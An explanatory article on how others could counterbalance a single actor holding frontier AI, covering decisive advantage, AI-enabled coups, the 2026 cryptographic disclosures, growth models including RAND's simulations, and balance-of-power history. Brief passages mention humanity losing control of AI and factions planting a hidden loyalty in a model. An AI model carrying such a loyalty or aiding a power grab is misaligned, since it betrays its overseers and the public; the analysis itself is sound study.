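# Counterbalancing power when one actor alone holds frontier technology

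## What would it mean for one actor alone to hold frontier technology?

Frontier technology is the most capable technology of its kind at a given time. Usually several actors have it or something close to it, but occasionally one actor has it alone, as the United States had the atomic bomb from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Everyone else then has to ask what would keep that actor from doing as it pleased. In recent years, people have asked this mostly about artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers and heads of AI companies expect AI systems to take over the work of improving AI, and expect the first actor with such systems to widen its lead over the others.

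A *sole holder* is a state, company or group that has a frontier technology when nobody else has anything comparable. A *counterweight* is anything that lets others resist, punish or refuse the sole holder, or that stops the holder from using its advantage. What counts as comparable depends on the task. A translation model a year behind the best is still useful, but a code-breaking model that falls just short of breaking the code is of very little use, so a small lead in code-breaking can amount to sole possession.

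In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called an advantage too large for anyone to resist a *decisive strategic advantage*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites the definition used on the EA Forum, a website of the effective altruism movement, under which an actor has such an advantage if it is strong enough to take control of the whole world. The definition concerns what the actor could do, whether or not it does it. Bostrom calls the outcome a *singleton*, meaning a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A sole holder could blackmail a neighbour or rig an election at home with a far smaller advantage, and counterweights matter in those cases too.

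### From a capable system to power over people

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt a definition from the sociologist Max Weber and define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. To gain power in this sense from a capable AI system, an actor has to deploy it, which means putting it to use on real tasks at scale, with the machines and people this takes.

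A model can lead on a capability index and still fall short as a worker. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on everyday tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the institute's own capability index, both fell short of its standard for an employee. In an earlier round of tests, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, the leading models did best on coding and data analysis and worst on designing experiments and interpreting the results. This evidence is modest, because the earlier round allowed each model only one attempt per task and no human help, which is harsher than the way a firm or an army would use it.

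If the holder gets past that, it could gain military, economic and political power. Amadori and colleagues collect the military uses that people expect, such as drone swarms and missile defences good enough to stop a nuclear retaliation. Cyberattacks might disable an opponent's means of hitting back before any fighting starts. Automated industry could multiply the holder's output until its economy was far larger than others, and Stead and Hobbs add that an actor could dictate terms to governments and industries that cannot do without its AI services. The holder could gain political power through mass surveillance and censorship, persuasion tailored to each person, or AI systems in the administration and the police that carry out orders human officials might have refused.

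Faster research would bring all of this within one actor's reach at about the same time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that total human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster. While AI does only a tiny share of the work, its growth barely affects the total. Suppose, for illustration, that human effort grows by 4 per cent a year and AI effort grows tenfold. When AI supplies one unit of work for every hundred that humans supply, total effort rises by about 13 per cent in the following year. When the two are equal, it rises more than fivefold. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century of technological progress could fit into less than a decade. They expect research to accelerate more in mathematics and computer science than in fields where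 researchers must wait for expensive experiments. If they are right, a sole holder would probably have new means of cyberattack well before it had new missile defences.

Many people doubt the premise. Amadori and colleagues use the name "replacement doctrine" for the view that AI will take over a large share of human tasks without giving anyone a military technology that prevails over all others. On that view, a sole holder would be enormously rich and hard to regulate, but the existing checks on rich and powerful actors would mostly still work. They also describe an "extinction doctrine", in which humanity loses control of such systems, leaving no holder to counterbalance.

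### A state, a company or a faction

A state that alone holds frontier technology has it in addition to an army, a police force and a tax base. The outside checks on such a state are mainly other states, which can arm, form alliances, threaten retaliation or refuse to trade. The domestic checks are legislatures, courts and the people who carry out the state's orders.

A company has no army, and its government can regulate it, prosecute it or take it over. Its suppliers, investors and staff can stop supporting it. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, is less sure that these constraints are enough to control it. The leading laboratories understand their systems better than regulators do and have far more money. The US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private US investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024. Segal also thinks such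 firms could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or regulation. A company and its own government depend on each other. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while the US military was using its model, Claude, to support operations in Iran.

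A faction is a smaller group inside a state or a company, such as a president with a few loyal officials, or some executives acting behind their board's back. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have historically needed a ruling coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them, and that company leaders have similarly needed boards and senior executives. AI systems that obey one person could make those people unnecessary, which is why people worry about AI-enabled coups. A faction can also gain its advantage suddenly, by hacking a model or giving it a hidden loyalty. Foreign governments are poorly placed to respond, because they cannot threaten a group they do not know exists, and punishing the whole country also hurts the people the faction is pushing aside. The most likely check on a faction is a colleague who notices what it is doing.

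These kinds of actor overlap. A government that takes over a company immediately becomes the holder of its technology, and a state in which nobody can refuse the leader is hard to tell from a faction.

Proposals for counterbalancing a sole holder differ in what they rely on:

- equal capability: rivals catch up, or never fall far behind
- the power to punish: others can inflict a loss that the holder will not accept, for example with nuclear weapons or by sabotaging its data centres
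- the holder's dependence on others: it needs chips, energy, materials or markets that they can withhold
- wide distribution: so many people have the technology, or a good version of it, that nobody is alone with it
- internal consent: the holder needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and they can decline
- commitment: the holder binds itself, by treaty, inspection or shared control, not to use its advantage

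Few of these checks work equally well on every holder. The threat of nuclear retaliation is aimed at states and makes little sense against a company in a friendly country. A walkout by engineers could cripple a company, but might do much less to a faction whose AI systems no longer need engineers.

### How far the world of December 2026 is from a sole holder

By the public measures, no company is close to holding frontier AI alone. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In late October, Mantell and Stewart listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 168, and both Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 166. The three companies were within three points of each other, while Epoch AI puts the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 at about eight points.

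Releases in November changed the ranking but left the top models about as close as before. Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to lead another scorecard, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The blogger Zvi notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable leads only at its maximum effort setting, and that at a more reasonable setting the top models tie at 62.

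All of these companies are American, though, so the answer may differ if one counts countries instead. Epoch AI found, in data running to December 2025, that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. According to Segal, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance (a measure of the computing power available for AI) in May 2025, and China had 15 per cent. Whether the United States already counts as a sole holder depends on whether a model seven months behind is "comparable", and on how far the US government can direct technology owned by several competing firms.

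Estimates from 2026 differ, even for the same model, on how far the closed frontier is ahead of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The UK's AI Security Institute placed the leading Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, partly because the model did worse in the center's private tests than in DeepSeek's own report. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* adds that the center probably has a political agenda, and that independent measurements showed a steady gap while the center's showed a growing one. On cybersecurity alone, Mantell and Stewart estimate that the best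 open-weight model is six to seven months behind.

Raw scores mislead more than dates do. On the Artificial Analysis index, Fable 5.2 has 65 points and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the lag could grow to nine months as the United States tightens its chip rules and American labs guard against copying. But Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, and Chinese models do somewhat worse on the tests it added, such as one that tracks how often a model makes things up. The engineer Sebastian Raschka keeps an early version of the index fixed to compare models across years. On that version, Kimi K3.1 Pro on its release day matched a model that Anthropic had released 64 days before, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of the project.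 On LiveBench, a benchmark of questions and puzzles, the best Chinese score in early October was 81.1 to Anthropic's 83.4, as reported in The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). There is no obvious way to convert that 3 per cent gap into months.

Most estimates of the US lead over China that are given in months fall between four and eight. Nobody seems to know whether that is a large lead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and got no clear answer. If progress continues at its present pace, Chinese labs will have models about as capable as today's best public ones by the summer of 2027. If AI starts to speed up its own development before then, a lead of months might be decisive, as some writers quoted by Amadori and colleagues believe.

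These figures also cover only models that outsiders can test. PYMNTS reported that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and that OpenAI offers it only to security customers it has approved. Companies have other models that they have not released to anyone. The public ranking of companies may therefore be wrong, and outsiders don't know how far a Chinese lab is from the best model inside an American company.

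### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Unreleased models have already produced knowledge that very few people share. On 2 December 2026, three US cybersecurity agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptographic systems now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. OpenAI and Anthropic then came forward in the *Joint statement from OpenAI and Anthropic on recent advances in cryptography*, which says that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The firms reported them promptly to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding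 their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

Here the steps from capability to power are fairly easy to trace. Knowing how to attack a cipher is a capability. To deploy it, an attacker would have to turn the mathematics into a working attack and run it against chosen targets. The attacker would gain power over others only by reading or forging something that mattered before the victims changed their cryptography. Victims can switch to the newer US standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Both companies have brought forward their own switch to these standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. Owners don't need frontier AI to switch their systems, and each system that switches reduces the finder's advantage.

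Two firms found weaknesses separately, which suggests that neither could have stayed alone with such knowledge for long. The firms seem to agree, since they remind readers that "American labs are not the only research labs". The US agencies expect these capabilities to spread to criminals and to adversaries of the United States, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI are near equals on every public index, so their similar results are weak evidence of what a lab seven months behind them could find. Outsiders cannot work out how long the first firm was alone with its finding without the dates of the discoveries. The statement also doesn't specify whether both firms found the same flaw.

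Outsiders had no say in this. Both firms chose to report what they had found. Another holder could have kept quiet, and a faction inside either company would have had good reason to. Most other governments and most operators of vulnerable systems heard about the problem after Washington did, and only in outline. An intelligence agency with the details could in principle read foreign traffic until the rest of the world had switched, though nothing in the joint statement suggests that one has done so. The National Security Agency, which both spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, is urging the owners of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. That makes most sense if the agency expects others to find the same attacks.

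## Would the lead last, or would others catch up?

Two firms found the cryptographic weaknesses separately, perhaps only weeks or months apart. How much such a head start matters depends on how fast the technology is improving. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for about two years, and customers can mostly swap one company's model for another's. Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that a lead of a few months could become an enormous difference in capability if AI took over most of the research that improves AI, a feedback loop known as an *intelligence explosion*.

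Suppose two companies follow the same path four months apart. If capability on some measure doubles every year, the leader is about 26 per cent ahead. If it doubles every month, the same four-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of 16. Cotra thinks a company in that position might have AI that neither governments nor rival systems could defend against, so people would have to rely on the company's own AI, such as Claude, to protect them from that same AI. The company might also keep its best model to itself and use it to develop weapons.

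The arithmetic assumes the follower goes through the same speed-up on the same schedule. A follower with too few chips could fall further behind, and one that can copy the leader's methods could gain ground. The gap also closes again once the leader's progress slows, because the follower reaches the same level four months later. A short lead lasts only if the leader uses it to get something the follower can't match afterwards, such as an economy that outgrows everyone else's.

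### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson works through that possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). At present, economies grow roughly exponentially. If two countries both grow by 3 per cent a year, one that starts eight times as large stays eight times as large. Davidson thinks this would change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI and robots able to do both the mental and the physical work that people do. A country could then spend its output on building more workers, who would produce more output, and its growth rate would rise as its economy grew. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

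Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

in which Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time, and k sets how strongly size feeds growth. On this curve the growth rate at any moment is k times current output. With k = 0.01 and starting outputs of 8 and 1, the larger economy at first grows by 8 per cent a year and the smaller by 1 per cent. After ten years the larger produces 8 / (1 − 0.8) = 40 and the smaller 1 / (1 − 0.1) = 1.11, so the ratio between them has gone from 8 to 36. At 12.5 years the larger economy's output becomes infinite. No real economy can do that, so the equation can only describe the stretch before land, energy or materials run short.

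Davidson also puts the argument in a way that avoids infinities, which is essentially Cotra's point in years instead of months. A country with 50 per cent more output than another is about 14 years ahead of it at 3 per cent growth. If both later reach the stage where output doubles every two years, and the leader is still 14 years ahead, it is seven doublings ahead and produces 128 times as much. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth by much.

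Trade weakens the argument considerably. Countries that trade with each other grow more as one large economy would, so the advantage goes to the largest trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If everyone had AGI and the other countries traded among themselves, they would outgrow the United States. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to pull away without trading with the rest.

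Davidson thinks the leader in AI might come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose from 1 to 8 per cent between 1500 and 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 73 per cent of the world total. The same calculation gives China two thirds. But Britain's rise took four centuries and came with an empire, so it is weak evidence about what AI would do. A bloc of countries could pass half sooner. Davidson counts the United States and its allies as already above half, although the shares listed add up to only 50.5 per cent, and the bloc would fall below half if Australia left.

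No country can make everything it needs, either. If America stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making chip machinery before it could expand its own chip production. Davidson replies that a sudden break might cut everyone's output to a third, which would leave the leader's share unchanged. If output was doubling every year or faster, the leader would soon recover the loss. It could also separate from the others gradually, or use the threat of separation to get better terms. But the leader's share stays the same only if the break cuts everyone's output by the same proportion. If the leader has 60 per cent of world output and loses two thirds of it, while the others lose only half of theirs, the two sides end up with equal output.

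### Copying, spying and selling

*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology to others, whether by sale, copying, theft or independent discovery. Davidson considers it the most serious objection. Followers can copy discoveries that the leader had to make, which helped Japan and China grow much faster than the United States for long stretches of the twentieth century. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it published a graph of how performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer. Davidson thinks the announcement made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also train their models on the outputs of any model they can buy access to, and take apart any robot or phone they get hold of.

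To stop this diffusion, a government would have to forbid its own companies from making profitable sales. The companies would have strong reasons to resist, because AI labour is worth most where there are factories and workers to use it, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. Davidson imagines American AI instructing German workers on how to build robots in existing German factories. The robots, and whatever they went on to build, would then be in Germany. Davidson concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to block diffusion. A small group that had taken power in a coup might make that effort, or a US-led bloc might make it against authoritarian states, as it has begun to do with controls on chip exports.

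Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks diffusion would be too slow to matter, because an intelligence explosion would not make people any faster at spying, leaking or taking products apart. Suppose engineers need 18 months to work out how a new machine was made and build their own. If the leader is advancing at 100 times the normal pace, it will have made 150 years of progress by then, and the copy will be worthless. Kokotajlo also expects fewer leaks, since a laboratory staffed by AI has hardly any humans who know its secrets or could spy on it.

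Davidson replies that the copiers would have AI too, and that copying should speed up about as much as inventing does. In the example above, AI that made the engineers ten times faster would cut the job to less than two months. The leader would still make 15 years of progress in that time. Davidson also thinks that spying and hacking spread technology much less than ordinary selling and publishing do.

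Most of the disagreement is about which AI the follower can use while the leader is moving fastest. Kokotajlo's argument is strongest if the leader keeps its best systems to itself and has no close rival. It's much weaker if two nearly equal companies are competing to sell their models abroad, since a German manufacturer could then buy a model close to the best. The follower's prospects also depend on how long factories take to build. If AI research runs into limits after a year but industry needs another decade to use the results, a follower that is six months late has time to catch up. Kokotajlo, however, expects industry to move quickly too.

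Even a single company might outgrow the rest of the world, though Davidson thinks it unlikely. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, and would then have to own more factories, machines and other physical capital than everyone else before the monopoly ended. The world's capital is worth about $400 trillion. If the company began with $1 trillion and had nine months, its capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson estimates that capital would take about a year to double just after AGI arrives, and at that rate the company would reach only $1.7 trillion. In a later note, Davidson found the scenario more plausible because the company's AI would be far beyond AGI by the time the race to build began.

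A country that got far ahead could also make its position permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If one country had 90 per cent of world output when space industry became practical, and claimed 90 per cent of the resources there, the others could later copy all its technology and still have only a tenth of them.

### RAND's model of a leader and a follower

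Davidson's equation leaves out diffusion. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models growth and diffusion together. It defines a *decisive economic advantage* as an economic lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance in time to matter. By this definition, a shrinking lead isn't decisive, however large it is, but even a small lead may be if it keeps growing.

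The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them. The first, x, is the gap in the quality of technology. The second, z, is the gap in deployment, meaning how much AI labour each bloc has at work in its economy. The third, h, is the gap in hardware such as chips and data centres. All of them are logarithms, so a gap of 0 means equality and a gap of 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. They change over time as follows:

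- rate of change of x = φ + λ₁x + β × (z or h, whichever is smaller)
- rate of change of z = ξ + ρx + λ₂z − τ(z − h), where the last term applies only if z is larger than h
- rate of change of h = ψ + μy + λ₃h

φ, ξ and ψ are head starts, which last for between three months and two years and then fade. The three λs set what each gap does when left alone. A negative value means that it shrinks through copying, imitation or the follower's own investment, and at −0.14 it halves in about five years. In an intelligence explosion λ₁ is positive, because the leader uses its better AI to improve its AI faster than the follower can. β measures how much the leader learns from having AI at work, and ρ measures how much better technology helps it put more AI to work. If the leader wants to run more AI than its hardware allows, τ holds deployment back. Finally, y is the gap in income, and μ measures how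 much of an income advantage goes into building more hardware.

Two gaps that would each shrink on their own can grow if each feeds the other. In a case that Sytsma calls the development flywheel, λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, and β and ρ are both 0.9. If the head starts are over, hardware is plentiful, and x and z are both 0.1, the leader is about 10 per cent ahead in both technology and deployment. Each gap would shrink by about 18 per cent in a year on its own. With the two linked, each gap loses 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 a year but gains 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 from the other, so both grow at a continuous rate of 70 per cent a year and double about once a year. After three years each gap is about 0.82, and the leader's technology is 2.3 times as good as the follower's and its deployment 2.3 times as large. If investment follows quickly, the income gap is the sum of the two, and the leader's income is about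 five times the follower's.

When hardware is not limiting, the blocs converge only if λ₁ + λ₂ is negative and λ₁λ₂ is greater than βρ. With the flywheel, λ₁ + λ₂ is −0.4, which meets the first condition, but λ₁λ₂ is 0.04, far less than the βρ of 0.81, so the blocs don't converge. According to the report's Appendix A, the same two conditions apply if investment is slow. Slow investment delays the income gap but doesn't prevent it.

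With these values, the leader eventually runs short of chips, because the deployment gap doubles every year while the hardware gap settles at only about a fifth of the deployment gap's size. Appendix A gives separate conditions for that situation. If investment is fast, the blocs converge when τ is greater than λ₂, λ₁ + λ₃ + μ is negative, and λ₁(λ₃ + μ) is greater than βμ. In the flywheel case, λ₃ is −0.2, μ is 0.1 and τ is 0.5. The first two conditions hold, but the third fails because λ₁(λ₃ + μ) is 0.02 and βμ is 0.09. The gaps still grow, but at about 15 per cent a year instead of 70. The leader then pulls ahead mainly by spending its extra income on hardware, which lets it run more AI, learn more from it and earn more.

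### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The runs simulated the two blocs over 20 years, with head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, each under fast and slow investment. Sytsma counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. To get that far ahead from an equal start, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for all 20 years.

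About half the runs (2,024) reached a hundredfold gap. The share ranged from 39 per cent with a three-month head start and slow investment to 62 per cent with a two-year head start and fast investment. The blocs converged in about a fifth of the runs, and the length of the head start barely affected that share. In the remaining 28 per cent, the gap grew so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years. A shorter essay with the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives the median time to a hundredfold gap as about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest runs took about three years.

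The figure of one half depends on the range Sytsma chose for λ₁, so it shouldn't be read as the probability of dominance. Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which meant that five runs in eight had an intelligence explosion by design. A hundredfold gap emerged in 1,942 of those roughly 2,500 runs (78 per cent), but in only 82 of the other 1,500 or so (about 5 per cent). If an intelligence explosion had a one-in-ten chance, the same results would give an overall figure of about 13 per cent. The upper limit of 0.50 is also partly a guess. Sytsma started from an estimate that automated research could make software progress about four times as fast, then assumed that half of this progress matters for the quality of technology and that a quarter of the leader's gain remains after others copy it.

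Almost all of the 82 runs without an intelligence explosion came from the hardware loop. Only two came from the flywheel alone, because most flywheels run into hardware limits. So a leader can in principle pull away by investing, even if copying is effective, but few combinations of values let it do so within 20 years.

Sytsma also took the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap and tested what would happen if the follower acted once the leader's income was five times its own. *Full-stack denial* slows the leader's research and limits its hardware, for instance by restricting its access to chips. *Ecosystem containment* limits how widely the leader's AI spreads in other markets. The table shows how often each strategy kept the gap below a hundredfold for the rest of the 20 years.

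| Follower's response at a fivefold gap | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works poorly against an intelligence explosion because even strong denial lowers λ₁ by only 0.06. A λ₁ of 0.3 would fall to 0.24, still well above zero, and the gap would continue to reinforce its own growth. Acting earlier helps. In these cases, strong denial averted a hundredfold gap about 25 per cent of the time when the follower acted early, compared with 11.5 per cent when it acted at a fivefold gap.

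Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than force, which fits the runs with an intelligence explosion better than those without one. Without an explosion, strong denial worked about equally well across the earlier starting points, and at a fivefold gap it averted three times as many cases as weak denial. These figures come from only about 80 runs, though. Sytsma also represents each policy as a change in the model's parameters, and the model doesn't test whether a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could make that change.

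Several assumptions push the results towards dominance. The model treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour. If a bloc has ten AI agents for each person, and each does as much as a person, its workforce is 11 times as large, with no diminishing returns from adding agents. Sytsma shows in an appendix that when people are still needed for some tasks, a lead in deployment matters less until AI does most of the work. The parameters also stay the same however large the gap becomes, although a follower that is far behind has more to copy. Sytsma notes that if catch-up grew stronger as the gap widened, the gap would become very large but would not grow forever.

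The model leaves out alliances and third countries, and it assumes AI always works as intended. Even a large income gap may not give the leader control, since a country with a hundredth of the leader's income may still be able to defend itself. Sytsma takes no position on whether economic dominance would lead to political or military dominance.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

In both Cotra's argument and the RAND model, a lasting lead is far more likely if better AI makes AI research much faster. Although AI was doing much of the work by late 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Its internal capability index had been rising at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. Tamindir's *Google, Kendi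 Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı*, a Turkish account of the report, adds that AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the laboratory's production code, but that only 11.9 per cent of code changes had minimal human involvement as of September. AI agents could run experiments and examine the results, while human researchers set the goals and decided which ideas to pursue.

A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of the laboratory, sounded more confident. He told the *Financial Times* that advances in recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps develop its successors, had contributed to Google's faster releases and better models, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. He gave no figure for the size of the effect, as unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes. In the same interview, he also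 credited investments and bets that DeepMind had made six or seven months earlier, and denied any sudden change, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*.

Both accounts may be true. The October report came out before Google released the last of the four Gemini 4 models that Kavukcuoglu was describing. AI could also save researchers a lot of time without making models improve much faster, if they spend that time waiting for computing power. Still, the October report is the better evidence because it rests on measurements. Kavukcuoglu had good reason to make progress sound fast, because investors were worried at the time about Alphabet's plan to spend $205 billion on AI in a year.

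Progress across the industry has sped up. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The timing suggests another cause, since the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and reward. Whatever the cause, by Cotra's arithmetic, if progress is twice as fast and a follower is still seven months behind, it trails by twice as many points.

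In a January interview, Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, said that shortages of memory chips were slowing everyone down and that commercial pressure was leading companies to publish less of their research, which slows diffusion (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). In the RAND model, scarce hardware usually holds a leader back, but less publication brings λ₁ closer to zero and makes a lead last longer.

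Google is a recent case of catching up. According to Xataka, the analysis firm SemiAnalysis dropped DeepMind from its list of frontier laboratories in August 2026. By late October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was within three points of the best models on Epoch AI's index. Few followers have Google's money or make their own chips, so this is weak evidence about whether a poorer country or company could catch up. But if Kavukcuoglu is right that self-improvement contributed, it helped a company that was behind close the gap. In both Cotra's argument and the RAND model, self-improvement helps the leader most, but that may be true only when the leader's AI is much better at research than any rival's.

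## What did other states do when one state alone led before?

The RAND model has only two blocs, so its follower has no potential allies. In practice, a state that can't match a leader alone can look for allies. Many international relations scholars expect states to do this whenever one of them becomes too strong, an expectation called *balance-of-power theory*. The theory starts from the fact that no world government protects one state from another. Kenneth Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), argues that states without such protection will try to offset any great concentration of power, whoever holds it. Even a leader that behaves well worries weaker states, because they can't know how it will behave later.

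*Hard Times for Soft Balancing* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2005) defines two ways states can balance. *Internal balancing* means building up one's own strength, and *external balancing* means combining strength with others in an alliance. Copying the leader's weapons and methods counts as internal balancing, so a follower that tries to catch up in AI is already balancing internally. Waltz's examples are mostly wars in which other European powers resisted a bid for dominance, such as the bids by Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler.

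Waltz expected American dominance after the Soviet collapse to be short-lived, partly because dominant powers take on too many tasks abroad and partly because others push back. But Waltz admitted that the theory doesn't predict when a new balance will form. In 2023, about three decades after the collapse, Brooks and Wohlforth still thought the United States was the only great power, while a reply on the Cato Institute's website called that view out of date. If an AI leader's lead grew as fast as in many of the RAND simulations, a delay of decades could be fatal to those behind it.

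### When the lead is too large to challenge

Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued against Waltz that a large enough lead discourages other states from opposing the leader. A state that opposes the leader has to pay for weapons and risk the leader's anger. A few allies may make that worthwhile if the lead is small, but if it is very large, even a broad coalition would fall short, and whoever joined it first would be the easiest to punish. Weaker states then do better to side with the leader, which scholars call *bandwagoning*. Wohlforth thought no state could match the United States in any of the main elements of power for decades.

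Paul (2005), in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy*, offers a different reason for the lack of resistance. The United States accounted for more than 47 per cent of the world's military spending in 2004–05, yet China, France, Germany, India and Russia neither raised their own spending much nor formed a military coalition. Paul thinks they saw no threat to their existence as states, and that those with nuclear weapons felt safer still. On Paul's account, they would have armed against a more threatening leader, whereas on Wohlforth's, such a leader might still have met little resistance if its lead was big enough. The years after 1991 can't settle which is right, because the United States had a very large lead and did not threaten the other major powers' independence.

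A longer record gives Wohlforth some support. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) examined alliances over five centuries and found that great powers often combined against a dominant power in Europe, but much less often against the leading sea power. Opposing coalitions were fewer and smaller when power at sea was more concentrated, and more states allied with the leader than against it. Levy and Thompson attribute this to sea powers wanting markets more than other great powers' territory. David Blagden objected that many leading sea powers were also islands, and that this mattered as much as their navies, according to *David Blagden publishes debate on alliance theory and sea power*, from Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations.

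A country that sells AI services around the world looks more like a trading sea power than Napoleon's France. Its customers might therefore be slow to unite against it, even as they came to depend on it.

A sole holder of a frontier technology may be very dangerous to weaker states even if it leaves the major powers alone and no coalition forms against it. Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, counts 13 years of war for the United States in the 22 years after the Cold War. Those 22 years made up less than a tenth of the country's history but included more than a quarter of its time at war. It fought Iraq (twice), Serbia and Afghanistan, none of which could deter an American attack.

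### Resistance through diplomacy and trade

States that won't arm against a leader may still use international institutions, economic measures and diplomacy to delay, frustrate or undermine its policies. Pape (2005), in *Soft Balancing against the United States*, calls this *soft balancing*. Pape and Paul think it could turn into an arms build-up or a military alliance if the leader became more aggressive. Paul's two cases are the opposition to American policy over Kosovo in 1999 and Iraq in 2002–03. In both, opponents kept the United States from getting the UN Security Council's approval for war, but it went to war anyway.

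Critics doubt that soft balancing is a distinct kind of behaviour. Lieber and Alexander (2005) argue in *Waiting for Balancing* that it looks the same as ordinary diplomatic friction. Brooks and Wohlforth propose counting an action as soft balancing only if a state would not have taken it against a weaker United States. Russia, for example, may have helped Iran's nuclear programme to weaken the United States, or because the exports were profitable. Brooks and Wohlforth compared soft balancing with four other explanations (economic interest, regional security, disagreement over a particular policy, and domestic politics) in four prominent cases, including the Iraq war. They found no evidence that the other major powers had acted because of American power itself.

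An older case is more encouraging. *Soft Balancing in the Americas* (Friedman and Long, 2015) describes how Latin American states tried to stop frequent US interventions between 1898 and 1936 by establishing international norms against them. The United States accepted the principle of non-intervention with reservations in 1933 and more fully in 1936. By then its occupations were expensive and unpopular at home, which gave it other reasons to stop. The campaign took more than three decades, and it could help only because the United States cared what its neighbours thought.

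### Leaders in older state systems

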